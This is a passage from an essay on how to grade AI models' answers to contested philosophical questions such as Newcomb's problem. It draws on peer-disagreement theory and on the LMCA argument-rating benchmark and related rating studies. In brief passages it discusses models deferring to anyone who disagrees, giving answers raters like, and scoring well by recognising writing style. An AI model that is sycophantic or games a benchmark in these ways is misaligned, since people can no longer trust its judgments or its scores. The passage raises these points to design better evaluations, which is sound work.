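A good reason to prefer geometric pooling is that it would be odd for a model's marks to depend on the order in which it heard two pieces of news. But geometric pooling gives anyone who is completely certain a veto. If one peer has a credence of 0, the pooled credence is 0 however many others disagree.

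Elga doesn't endorse either formula, and he points out that his view doesn't always amount to averaging. If two people independently assign a claim a probability of 0.8, each learns that another good judge also finds it likely, so both might reasonably end up above 0.8. An evaluator who wants a single correct figure should therefore specify in the question which formula to use.

### What if one of them reasoned better?

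Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, argues that someone who has examined the evidence carefully and judged it correctly can keep her view when a peer disagrees. Elga calls this the right-reasons view. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in a claim and its peer has a credence of 0.2. On this view, if the arguments support 0.2, the peer can stay there and the model should come all the way down to 0.2. Kelly adds that the peer can think the model made a mistake this time and still regard it as an equal, just as two equally good chess players don't draw every game.

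Kelly uses Newcomb's problem to test the idea of deferring to experts. In one imagined world, philosophers are evenly divided between taking one box and taking two. In another, they know the same arguments, but all of them happen to find the case for one-boxing more convincing. Kelly doubts that a student who has studied all the arguments should reach a different view in the second world. The student could work out that well-informed people might have disagreed, and an argument's popularity doesn't make it any better or worse.

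Christensen replies that the student should be less confident of one-boxing in the divided world. Everyone already knows that a good reasoner could disagree, but an actual disagreement makes it more likely that someone has made a mistake, and that person might be the student. He compares her to a doctor who calculates a dose and then learns that she had earlier taken a drug that makes 99% of people get such calculations wrong. The doctor should have someone check the dose, even if she is among the 1% who get them right. I see no good way for the right-reasons view to explain why this doctor should doubt a calculation that she did correctly.

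Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, accepts that a peer's opinion deserves some weight but rejects the view that it deserves equal weight. Suppose one person has a credence of 0.8, a peer has 0.2, and their shared evidence supports 0.2. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5, whatever the evidence supports. Kelly objects that this makes the evidence irrelevant once both people have formed their opinions.

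His other example is more worrying for anyone testing AI models. The evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but two people misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. They meet and average their credences to 0.8. Neither has a good reason for such a high credence, and meeting someone who made a similar mistake doesn't give them one. A grader who checked only whether they had averaged correctly would give both full marks.

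Kelly's alternative is the total evidence view, which holds that the rational credence depends on both the original evidence and the peers' opinions about it. Someone who judged the evidence correctly should usually move a little toward their peers' opinions, but less than someone who misjudged it.

The right-reasons view and the total evidence view are sensible accounts of what people should believe, but they are hard to grade by because the grader has to know what the arguments support before marking anyone. An evaluator who knew what the arguments about Newcomb's problem support could have written an ordinary answer key.

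### Can different credences both be rational?

The examples so far depend on the assumption that the evidence supports one particular credence. Kelly calls this assumption the Uniqueness Thesis, and people who reject it are called permissivists. He describes two people with the same evidence, one with a credence of 0.7 and the other with a slightly lower one, who each regard the other's credence as perfectly reasonable. It is hard to see why either would have to change their credence.

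Christensen argues against this relaxed attitude with a medical case. Two doctors examine the same patient and consider diagnosis A, which is simpler, and diagnosis B, which fits the data slightly better. One doctor gives A a probability of 65% and B 35%, and the other reverses the figures. The treatment for A is excruciating. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to admit that her colleague's figures are just as well supported and then order the painful treatment anyway. She should either think that her colleague has weighed the evidence badly or move toward the colleague's view. Christensen credits a similar argument to a 2005 paper by Roger White. Kelly calls that paper the most formidable case for uniqueness, although White doesn't go so far as to endorse the thesis.

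Kelly thinks that the equal weight view depends on uniqueness. Christensen disagrees, because even if the evidence permits a range of credences, a large gap between two people's credences suggests that at least one of them is outside that range. That seems right for answers A and B, since allowing both 0.05 and 0.95 is a far more extreme claim about rationality than allowing both 0.69 and 0.7.

A permissive grader gives full marks to any credence within the permitted range. This looks well suited to contested questions, but the results depend on the range someone chooses. With a range of 0.2 to 0.8, C and D pass and A and B fail, while with a range of 0.05 to 0.95, all four pass and the test doesn't distinguish between them.

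### Why philosophical disputes are harder

Two diners who disagree about a bill can settle it with a calculator, and they can judge each other's reliability from past bills. Two philosophers who disagree about Newcomb's problem have no such record, because nobody has established who was right about it or about similar problems. Each may respect the other's intelligence and knowledge, but these are weaker evidence of equal reliability than a track record would be.

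Philosophical questions are also closely connected. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many related questions, such as whether people have souls and whether rights are central to ethics. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she still thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about this one. If Ann sets those questions aside too, she has too little left to judge Beth by. Elga concludes that the equal weight view gives no definite advice about such deep disagreements.

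This protects the equal weight view from the objection that it would make people give up every controversial opinion. But it also lets people discount those who disagree with them most. Christensen, by contrast, thinks that philosophers who disagree are fairly often peers, that even the best of them make frequent mistakes, and that many should be less confident than they are.

Newcomb's problem seems more like the restaurant case than Ann and Beth's dispute does. One-boxers and two-boxers agree about the story and the arithmetic, and usually about what each theory recommends. A two-boxer can therefore judge a one-boxer's skill on the many questions they answer the same way. But they probably also disagree about related problems, such as a prisoner's dilemma played against a copy of oneself, so the evaluator still has to decide who counts as a peer.

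### Marking the four answers

The PhilPapers Survey recorded philosophers' verdicts but not their credences. Applying the equal weight view to it therefore requires an assumption, such as that every one-boxer shares A's credence of 0.95 and every two-boxer shares B's 0.05. With 44% of philosophers favoring one box and 56% favoring two, the average credence is then 0.45. (Geometric pooling gives 0.41.) Among decision theorists, who heavily favor two boxes, the average is 0.25.

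Nobody knows what the arguments support, so the other rows are based on assumptions about it. In the row for the total evidence view, the target is halfway between what the arguments are assumed to support and the average philosopher's view, but only as an illustration.

| Grading rule | Target credence in one-boxing | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight, with all philosophers as peers | 0.45 | C |
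| Equal weight, with decision theorists as peers | 0.25 | B |
| Right reasons, if the arguments support 0.9 | 0.9 | A |
| Right reasons, if the arguments support 0.1 | 0.1 | B |
| Total evidence, if the arguments support 0.9 | 0.68 | D |
| Permissive, with a range of 0.2 to 0.8 | Anything in the range | C and D |

Each of the four answers comes first under at least one rule. If all philosophers count as peers, the equal weight rule ranks the answers C, D, B, A, the same order as distributional scoring. The equal weight view therefore gives evaluators a reason to grade a model's own credence against a poll, but only if they accept the view.

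An evaluator can avoid choosing a group of experts by testing how a model revises its credence. The evaluator asks for the model's credence, tells it that a peer who knows the same arguments has a credence of 0.2, and asks again. If the rule is to average the two credences, A should drop from 0.95 to about 0.58 and D from 0.6 to 0.4, while B should rise from 0.05 to about 0.13. Each model can get full marks whatever its initial credence.

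A model could also pass by giving way to anyone who disagrees, so the evaluator should repeat the test with someone who is clearly not a peer. In Christensen's restaurant example, if a child just learning arithmetic says $45, the adult who got $43 needn't change her mind much. A model that shifts its view as much for a beginner as for an expert is being agreeable rather than weighing evidence.

### Philosophers disagree about conciliation too

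Conciliatory views face an objection from their own subject matter:

- **S1.** If peers reject a claim, one should become less confident in it.
- **S2.** Many epistemologists whom a conciliationist regards as peers reject S1.
- **C.** So a conciliationist should become less confident in S1.

The argument makes S1 hard to follow, though it doesn't show that S1 is false. Suppose a conciliationist has a credence of 0.9 in S1 and meets a steadfast peer whose credence is 0.2. If she averages the two, her credence falls to 0.55, and she is barely convinced that she should have averaged. It is then unclear what she should do about the next disagreement.

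Weatherson argues in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that defenders of equal weight can't answer their critics by denying that those critics are experts on disagreement. Their own view requires them to judge the critics' expertise without relying on the reasoning in dispute.

Elga took up the objection in a 2010 paper, *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*. He accepts that a conciliatory view is incoherent if it applies to itself, so he holds that one should conciliate about other matters but not about how to respond to disagreement. To show that this exemption isn't arbitrary, he compares rules for forming beliefs with a magazine that reviews both appliances and other consumer magazines. If it recommends one toaster but also tells readers to follow a rival that recommends another, nobody can follow all of its advice. To be consistent, it has to rank itself first. Elga thinks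 that any fundamental rule for forming beliefs likewise must not recommend against itself.

This explains why a conciliatory rule needs an exemption, but not why anyone should adopt the rule. Steadfast views are consistent without an exemption. Kelly holds that disagreement is not a good reason to doubt a view, and he applies this to disagreement about his own thesis, though he admits he finds it unsettling. Christensen joked in an interview with 3:16 AM that he is probably slightly more confident in conciliationism than conciliationism permits.

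An evaluator who grades models by the equal weight rule has therefore replaced one contested question with another. Theory-relative scoring can help here, as it did with EDT and CDT. Elga and Kelly could both accept 0.55 as the answer to "What credence should someone at 0.9 adopt after learning that a peer is at 0.2, if peers should average their credences?"

### Is a model a peer?

Kelly counts two people as peers if they are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. A leading model may be nearly as familiar with the arguments as an expert, since its training text probably includes much of the published debate. Claude Fable 5's 98% on DTBench's capability questions suggests that it can apply the main theories well. But Elga's definition depends on who is more likely to be right when the two disagree,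 and neither models nor philosophers have a track record on contested questions.

The bigger difficulty is that a model's judgment may not be independent of the experts'. Elga accepts that the opinions of 99 peers who assessed a question independently should swamp one's own, but he notes that the weight of many peers depends on how independently they reached their conclusions. Models learned decision theory largely from the experts' own writing. Suppose ten experts split six to four, and a model trained on their papers repeats the majority's verdict. Counting the model as an eleventh expert makes the split seven to four, although nobody has made a new judgment. It is also hard to say how far a model should move toward the experts, because its credence may already reflect their opinions, in which case averaging would count them twice.

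Answers from copies of one model are even less independent. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. This shows that each model's preference was stable under the question asked, but the 200 answers are not 200 separate opinions. The count also makes Fable's view look more specific than it is, because Fable often added that it favors the broader family of theories popular on LessWrong.

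### When every model agrees

The seven models that all one-boxed in the informal test of early 2026 resemble the philosophers in Kelly's unanimous world. On Kelly's view, their agreement adds nothing to the arguments, but on Christensen's, it could be evidence for one-boxing if the models were peers who had reached their views independently.

The test was too small to reveal much about why the models agreed. The tester asked for each model's "personal" answer in a prompt that also contained another puzzle, and did not repeat the question thousands of times as a rigorous study would. Two of the models had access to the tester's account, which may have included saved preferences, though anonymous attempts gave about the same results. The models may have found the better argument, but they may also have been trained on similar texts or learned to give answers that human raters like.

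*The One-Word Census* (Parikh 2026), a much larger study, shows how strongly models can agree when no argument favors their answer. In it, 105 models named a member of each of 96 categories, usually eight times per category. When asked for a tree, they answered "oak" 95% of the time. Models that avoided the most popular answer often chose the same alternative. For example, 91% of the condiment answers other than "ketchup" were "mustard".

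People's answers vary more than the models' do. Parikh compared the models with published data on the first examples that people gave in 20 of the categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. The gap is large, but the comparison is rough because the people were American undergraduates from around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could.

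Of 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on, so thinking for longer didn't make the models more independent either.

Parikh didn't test contested questions, and naming a tree is very different from weighing arguments about Newcomb's problem. Agreement also varied by category, and the most popular virtue, honesty, got only 23% of the answers. We therefore can't infer from the census why models one-box, but it makes a shared habit a serious possibility.

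Parikh also looked at when this conformity appears in training. In the open model OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most popular choice rose from 23% to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses. Part of the rise came from the model learning to answer the question at all. The model ranked the most popular answer above the other leading candidates in 68% of categories both before and after fine-tuning, so the preference was already present before this stage.

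Kelly imagines a tyrant who kills every one-boxer on Newcomb's problem, leaving only philosophers who favor two-boxing. Their agreement shouldn't count as evidence for two-boxing. *Conciliationism and Merely Possible Disagreement* uses a tyrant case to argue that even conciliationists must sometimes take account of disagreement that could have occurred but didn't. Training can likewise make an answer more common among models without there being a better argument for it, so an evaluator should ask what the models would have answered if their developers had trained them differently.

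Unanimity among models is much stronger evidence when they judge independently. Suppose one-boxing and two-boxing start out equally likely to be right, and each of seven models has a 60% chance of picking the right one. If they judge independently and all choose one box, the odds in its favor are (0.6/0.4)⁷, or about 17 to 1, which is a probability of 94%. If all seven repeat a single judgment, the probability is still 60%.

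## Grading the argument instead of the conclusion

Philosophy teachers regularly mark essays on questions that their colleagues still argue about, and they grade the reasoning. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Problem Set 5* (2019), from a course on paradoxes, explains the policy to students about to work on Newcomb's problem. The grade depends on the answer, and usually on the justification too, when a question has a correct answer, but it depends entirely on the justification when there is no clear answer, because it should still be clear whether the student's reasons are good.

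Most of the set avoids contested questions by asking what EDT or CDT recommends, but one question asks students both to work out what EDT recommends and to say whether that is intuitively correct. The opaque box now holds $100 or nothing, the other box holds $10, and the predictor is right 60% of the time. A follower of EDT expects $60 from taking one box and $50 from taking both. But if she looks inside the opaque box before choosing, she will take both, since she then gains $10 whatever she has seen. Looking lowers her expected winnings from $60 to $50, so under EDT she should refuse to look, even for free. Instructors may disagree about whether this is intuitively correct, but they can all tell whether a student understands why looking lowers her expected winnings.

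According to MIT's *The Pink Guide to Taking Philosophy Classes*, a student can get an A for defending the opposite of the instructor's favored conclusion. The philosopher Jim Pryor goes further in his guidelines for students, writing that graders may disagree about the correct conclusion but "will have no trouble agreeing" about how well a student has argued. He offers no evidence for this, and an evaluator needs some before building a benchmark on it.

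### Why arguments might be easier to judge

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) present LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a benchmark that tests how well an AI model judges arguments on questions that have no accepted way to resolve them. They argue that evaluating philosophical arguments is less controversial than evaluating philosophical conclusions, especially when people know the context and rate one feature at a time. They also argue that evaluating arguments helps people reach better conclusions.

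Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob has two possible objections. He could argue that the rightness of an act doesn't depend only on its consequences, and use trolley cases to make this intuitive, or he could argue that utilitarianism breaks down when the amounts of good and bad are infinite. Cooper and colleagues think that people who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree on a lot about these objections. The trolley objection is more central, but it will always depend on intuitions. The infinity objection is harder to dispute, but it is nearly irrelevant if Alice was defending utilitarianism only for finite cases.

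Cooper and colleagues admit that they can't easily justify the first claim theoretically, so they appeal to experience. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often accept that certain arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. But this is weaker support than it may seem, because two sides can both consider an argument important and still disagree about how strong it is. One-boxers and two-boxers, for example, both teach the dominance argument but may not agree on its strength. The ratings in LMCA are more direct evidence.

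### How LMCA works

Each item in LMCA pairs a position text, which defends a view, with a critique that argues against it. The position texts come from books, blogs, student coursework and other sources, and cover subjects such as decision theory, ethics and AI safety. The critiques come from both people and language models. To find difficult critiques, Cooper and colleagues had models generate many and kept some on which the best AI judges disagreed.

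By August 2026, the dataset had 560 position texts, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 expert ratings. (The first version, from September 2025, had 442, 951 and 1,458.) A short critique takes an expert about 5 to 15 minutes to rate. The expert gives it a number from 0 to 1 on each of seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What the rater estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
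| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it does nothing for the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Strength multiplied by centrality estimates how much of the position the critique refutes. A critique that completely refutes a claim carrying a quarter of the position's weight scores 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. The rater starts from this product and adjusts it for things like insight, errors and padding to reach the overall rating.

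Multiplying strength by centrality also removes some disagreements that don't matter. One position text recommends approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it lets them vote honestly. A critique replies that voters still have to think strategically about where to draw the line. Four raters scored the critique's strength from 0.55 to 0.94, but those who rated it stronger didn't always rate it more central. Their products ranged only from 0.21 to 0.34, and their overall ratings from 0.27 to 0.35.

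Appeals to authority earn no points for strength under the rubric. The critique "most philosophers think dualism is false" gets a 0 unless it also gives a reason to reject dualism, and "most decision theorists take both boxes" would get a 0 as a critique of one-boxing. LMCA measures whether a model can judge the arguments themselves, so these appeals get no credit even if expert opinion is evidence, as a conciliationist might object.

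### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position text in LMCA claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers consider impossible. Its argument is roughly:

- **D1.** Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
- **D2.** Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
- **C.** So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and according to the position text, both premises are purely descriptive. D1 states what somebody believes, and D2 states that her beliefs are true.

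One critique is that D1 already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because D1 is only a report of a moral belief. Someone who thinks that nobody ever ought to do anything could still accept that Aunt Dahlia believes otherwise. Another critique is that D2 implies a moral claim. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then we ought to do whatever she thinks we ought to do.

Three experts rated both critiques. Cooper and colleagues also report how Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rated the critique of D1.

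| | Critique of D1: experts | Critique of D1: Claude Opus 4 | Critique of D2: experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

Opus 4 noticed that D1 describes a belief, which should have led it to reject the critique. But it decided that the belief's content "smuggles in" a moral claim, and called the critique excellent. This was one of its largest errors on the dataset. Cooper and colleagues consider the error fairly typical, in that the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing models some worked examples made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these errors.

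The case is good evidence that experts can agree about a bad argument. The ratings of 1 for the other critique are a little more open to question. The position text's writer thinks that a claim about whether someone's beliefs are true is descriptive, whatever the beliefs are about. A philosopher who shares that view would probably rate the critique of D2 lower.

### Scoring a model's judgments

To score a model, an evaluator compares its ratings with the experts'. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues mainly used the weighted pairwise ranking error, which checks whether the model puts critiques of the same position in the right order. Suppose an expert gives one critique an overall rating of *r*₁ and another a lower rating of *r*₂. The model's loss on the pair is:

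- 0 if it also rates the first critique higher
- (*r*₁ − *r*₂)/2 if it rates them equally
- *r*₁ − *r*₂ if it rates the second critique higher

The evaluator averages the losses over all the pairs for a position, then over all the positions. Reversing two critiques that the expert rated 0.45 and 0.43 produces a loss of only 0.02, which is sensible because such a small difference may be noise.

This measure doesn't depend on how good the model thinks a critique is in absolute terms. Emery Cooper, one of the raters, gave the bad Aunt Dahlia critique 0 and the good one 1, while Opus 4 gave the bad one 0.9. If Opus 4 had given the good one 0.95, its loss on the pair would have been 0, even though it had seriously misjudged the bad one. A score of 0.85 for the good one would have raised the loss to 1, the maximum.

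The error shows up in a second measure from 2025. Half of this measure is the gap between the overall ratings, and the other half is a weighted combination of the gaps on the other dimensions. Compared with Emery Cooper's ratings, Opus 4's loss on the critique of D1 is 0.73, which is the sum of 0.5 × 0.9 for the overall rating, 0.2 × 0.9 for the product of strength and centrality, and 0.1 × 1 for correctness.

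On the ranking measure, random ratings had a loss of 0.173, while GPT-5, the best model tested in 2025, had a loss of 0.080. Letting models reason before answering made little difference. It slightly helped Claude Opus 4.1 and slightly hurt Claude Sonnet 4. Cooper and colleagues guessed that developers had trained this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, and that it didn't carry over to philosophy.

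The current score is simpler. Epoch AI explains that it is the Pearson correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A model scores 100 if its ratings rise and fall exactly in proportion to the experts'. For example, if the experts rate three critiques 0, 0.5 and 1, a model that rates them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 scores 100, even though it rates the worst critique too high and the best too low.

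Scoring models by correlation avoids a problem with squared error, which rewards a model for guessing the typical rating. The average overall rating in the 2025 dataset was a bit over 0.3, and only a few leading models had a lower squared error than they would have had by giving every critique that average. A model that gives every critique the same rating gets no credit under correlation.

Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even a model with the best possible judgment wouldn't match them exactly. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that such a model would score about 85. This estimate allows for random differences between raters, but not for mistakes they share. If all the raters overrate a certain kind of argument, a model that judges it correctly will lose marks.

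### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

LMCA is the largest part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues introduced in August 2026 to track how well models reason about questions that neither experiments nor proofs can settle. They hope models with this skill will help people reduce the risks of advanced AI.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
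| LMCA | Judging arguments | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Logical consistency of beliefs and preferences | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench capability questions | Applying decision theories | 20% | About 100 |

On this scale, random guessing would score 0. The ceiling for the whole index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would begin to saturate about a year later.

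The index measures how well a model judges arguments but not how well it writes them, which an evaluator must measure to grade answers A to D. LMCA can help with this too. One model writes a new critique of a position text, and a second model rates it after seeing the rubric and the experts' ratings of other critiques of the same text. Cooper and colleagues find these ratings fairly accurate and hope to add this test to the index.

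### How closely the raters agree

Raters first work without seeing each other's ratings. When two of them differ widely, they discuss the critique, and either can add a new rating if the other has pointed out something they missed. The dataset also keeps the original rating.

For a more careful check in 2025, four people rated the same 52 critiques and two others rated some of them. They then spent 7 to 8 hours in meetings discussing their differences. Cooper and colleagues told them to change a rating only in response to reasons, not just because others disagreed. Without this instruction, the raters could have reached agreement by splitting the difference, as the equal weight view recommends.

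On the measure that gave Opus 4 a loss of 0.73, the raters' initial ratings were 0.08 to 0.13 away from the group's final average. After discussion they were 0.06 to 0.07 away, while GPT-5's ratings were 0.17 away. The raters' distances are somewhat understated because the average includes each rater's own final ratings. But GPT-5 was also further away than a human rater when both were compared with one other person. On 209 critiques, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings were 0.14 away from Emery Cooper's first ratings, and GPT-5's were 0.21 away.

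Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or had different views about how much detail a critique needs. Three remained after discussion. One concerned a position text claiming that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removes their legs at birth. It argues that the two must be equally free to walk, since both face the same constraints all their lives. Four raters gave this critique 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78 because they disagreed about how compelling the example was.

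These results support the claim that people can agree about arguments, at least within this group. But nearly all the ratings come from a few researchers who work together. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the August 2026 version. With 2,140 ratings in total, at most 679 critiques can have a second rater, so at least 782 were rated by only one person. Four of the six raters from 2025 now work on the same team at Redwood Research. They may well share views about what makes a good argument, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

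Writing style is another problem. The software hides who wrote a critique, but raters can often tell when a language model did. Model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the team wrote are almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognizing the style. As a made-up example, suppose half the critiques come from people and average 0.45, the other half come from models and average 0.15, and the standard deviation of all the ratings is 0.3. A model that gave every human-written critique the same rating and every model-written critique a lower one would have a correlation of 0.5 with the experts' ratings, and would score 50 without following any of the arguments. An evaluator could measure the real effect by having one model rewrite all the critiques in the same style.

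### Would a one-boxer and a two-boxer agree?

Suppose a position text argues for taking one box because the agent can then expect $990,000 instead of $11,000, and a critique gives the dominance argument for taking both. A one-boxer and a two-boxer might rate the critique like this:

| Dimension | One-boxer | Two-boxer |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | 0.5 | 1 |
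| Clarity | 1 | 1 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | 0.2 | 0.9 |

These hypothetical ratings show where the problem would arise. Both raters can see that the argument is clear and relevant, but they disagree about P1, the premise that an agent must not choose an option that is worse in every state she can't influence. The critique refutes the position if P1 is true and fails if P1 is false. So to rate the critique's strength, they have to take a view on the question they disagree about.

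Cooper and colleagues recognize this. They note that a whole position text might depend on a contentious view, such as one-boxing, and that the ratings for strength and correctness would then "essentially have to adjudicate" that view. They found that such dependence caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation did. In one encouraging but single case from their careful check, raters also largely agreed about the strength of a critique although they held opposite views about its conclusion.

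The rubric partly solves this by defining a critique's strength as how much it should move someone who found the position compelling and hadn't yet thought of the objection. A one-boxer can admit that the dominance argument should make such a person less confident, and a two-boxer can admit that it wouldn't settle the question, so both might rate it around 0.6. But the raters didn't always agree on how much this imagined reader should know. In one example, the position is that selecting a deaf embryo is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby, and the critique relies on the view that an act can be wrong only if it harms a particular person. That view is attractive at first, but there are well-known arguments against it. The critique deserves a high rating if the imagined reader hasn't heard those arguments and a lower one if she has.

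Philosophers sometimes judge an argument independently of its conclusion. Spencer and Wells take both boxes but reject the standard dominance argument for doing so. Both one-boxers and two-boxers reject the careless form of that argument, which ignores whether the agent can influence what happens. Agreement seems easiest for arguments with a definite mistake, like the critique of D1. It is hardest for each side's best argument, because the disputed premise is the only thing left to judge.

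An evaluator could test this directly by recruiting committed one-boxers and two-boxers to rate the same arguments without discussing them. If raters agreed with the other camp's ratings about as often as with their own camp's, the ratings would be a fair basis for marking answers to Newcomb's problem. If they agreed much more within each camp, the evaluator would need to report two sets of marks, one for each camp.

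### Five moral skills

Evidence from raters outside Redwood Research is more mixed. *Discerning What Matters* divides moral competence into five skills: noticing the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, explaining why they matter, combining them into a judgment, and recognizing what further information would help. For each scenario, six models and some human participants completed one task per skill. Members of the public then compared two sets of answers at a time and chose the better one for each skill, without having to agree with its verdict.

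On standard scenarios, people's judgments implied that GPT-4o would beat the non-experts at noticing relevant features 58% of the time. On the new scenarios, which hid those features among irrelevant details, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have beaten them only 41% of the time. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

In the second experiment, professional moral philosophers' answers were not rated significantly better than those of non-experts on any skill. Philosophical training may not help with everyday moral problems, or the judges, who were members of the public, may not have noticed or valued what philosophers do well. The selection of answers would also have helped the non-experts, because the researchers used only each group's best answer to each scenario and usually had more non-experts than philosophers to choose from.

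In the second experiment, an average of 73% of judges chose the majority's answer in each comparison. About nine people judged each pair, and if nine people chose at random, the majority would include 64% of them on average. Agreement was therefore above chance, but only about a quarter of the way from chance to unanimity. Style may also have influenced the judges, since the models wrote differently from the people. So asking people to assess reasoning doesn't guarantee that they will agree, especially if they have neither training nor a detailed rubric.

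### Philosophers who preferred the AI's answers

People can also agree on a rubric and later feel that it doesn't measure what matters. Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, followed 16 philosophy scholars and students in China for three years. Each year, the participants proposed questions they thought would best distinguish a person from an AI. Eleven philosophers with doctorates each answered one question, and an OpenAI model answered all of them. The participants then rated the anonymous answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, clarity, coherence, rigor, depth and originality, using a rubric they had written together.

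| Year | Model | Average rating of AI answers | Average rating of human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

By 2025, the AI's answers scored higher on all six dimensions, including originality (3.8 to 3.6). Yet in interviews that year, participants were more convinced than before that AI can't really do philosophy. They argued that it has no experience of life and never challenges the assumptions behind a question. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that participants had "sharpened the boundaries" of what they considered genuinely philosophical thinking.

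Weinberg suggests that the participants may have been moving the goalposts, but he also reports the researchers' kinder reading, that the study made them think harder about what philosophy is. Both could be true. An evaluator could find out more by adding "questions assumptions" to the rubric and having raters score the answers without knowing their source. If the AI answers get low marks on this criterion, the old rubric was incomplete. If they get high marks, the objection is probably about who wrote the answers, not their quality.

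The study is too small to show that GPT-4.5 was better at philosophy than professors. A few participants dropped out, several were undergraduates, and the philosophers who wrote the human answers were paid only 40 yuan a year, so they may not have tried very hard. Meng and colleagues also report average scores without saying how closely the raters agreed, so we can't tell whether the raters applied the rubric by the same standard.

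### The AI Philosophy Competition

The AI Philosophy Competition, organized by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, will provide another test. It invited essays on any philosophical topic, provided that AI had mostly written them. Entrants could submit up to three essays by October 31, 2026, and had to explain how they produced each one. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Kenny Easwaran, and the results are due at the end of January 2027.

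In *AI Philosophy Competition* (Leiter Reports, 2026), the philosopher Brian Leiter calls the judges good but notes that they lean toward fairly technical areas of philosophy, where one might expect language models to do better. Judges from those areas may also value formal precision more than other philosophers do. A winning essay would therefore be better evidence about AI's ability in, say, formal epistemology than in philosophy as a whole.

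Since AI wrote most of every entry, judges can't favor human authors, as raters of a mix of human and AI essays might. But a list of winners won't show whether the judges agreed. For that, the organizers would have to publish each judge's scores from before the judges discussed the essays. It would be especially useful to see how judges rated essays that argued against their own published views.

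### A short rubric for the four answers

Pryor grades essays on how well the student understands the issue, how good the arguments are, and how clear the writing is. For example, we can mark answers A to D from 0 to 2 on each of these. An answer scores 1 for understanding if it shows a grasp of one side and 2 if it explains both. It scores 1 for argument if it gives a relevant reason for its conclusion and 2 if it also answers the main objection.

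| Answer | Understanding | Argument | Clarity | Total out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A and B reach opposite conclusions but get the same mark, because each gives a familiar reason and ignores the familiar reply to it. C loses marks for giving no reasons, not for being undecided. Pryor accepts essays that find two positions equally strong, but he asks students to defend that claim like any other.

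D's result is more surprising. D explains the dispute far better than the others and identifies the premise that divides the two sides, but it gets no marks for argument because it recommends one box "on balance" without giving a reason. If it added that P1 loses its appeal when an agent's choice is such strong evidence about the box, it would get 5. If it also answered the two-boxer's objection that this confuses evidence with causes, it would get 6. A version that recommended both boxes could earn the same marks by giving a reason and answering an objection to it.

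The marker's opinion can still affect the scores under this rubric. A convinced two-boxer might think that "one-boxers get rich" is no reason and give A a 0 for argument, which would put B ahead. Adding up separate scores also has a weakness, since C gets 2 marks for clearly saying almost nothing. LMCA avoids this by starting the overall rating from strength and centrality. For example, the critique of D1 got full marks for clarity from all three experts but an overall rating of almost zero.

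## Checking consistency when no answer key exists

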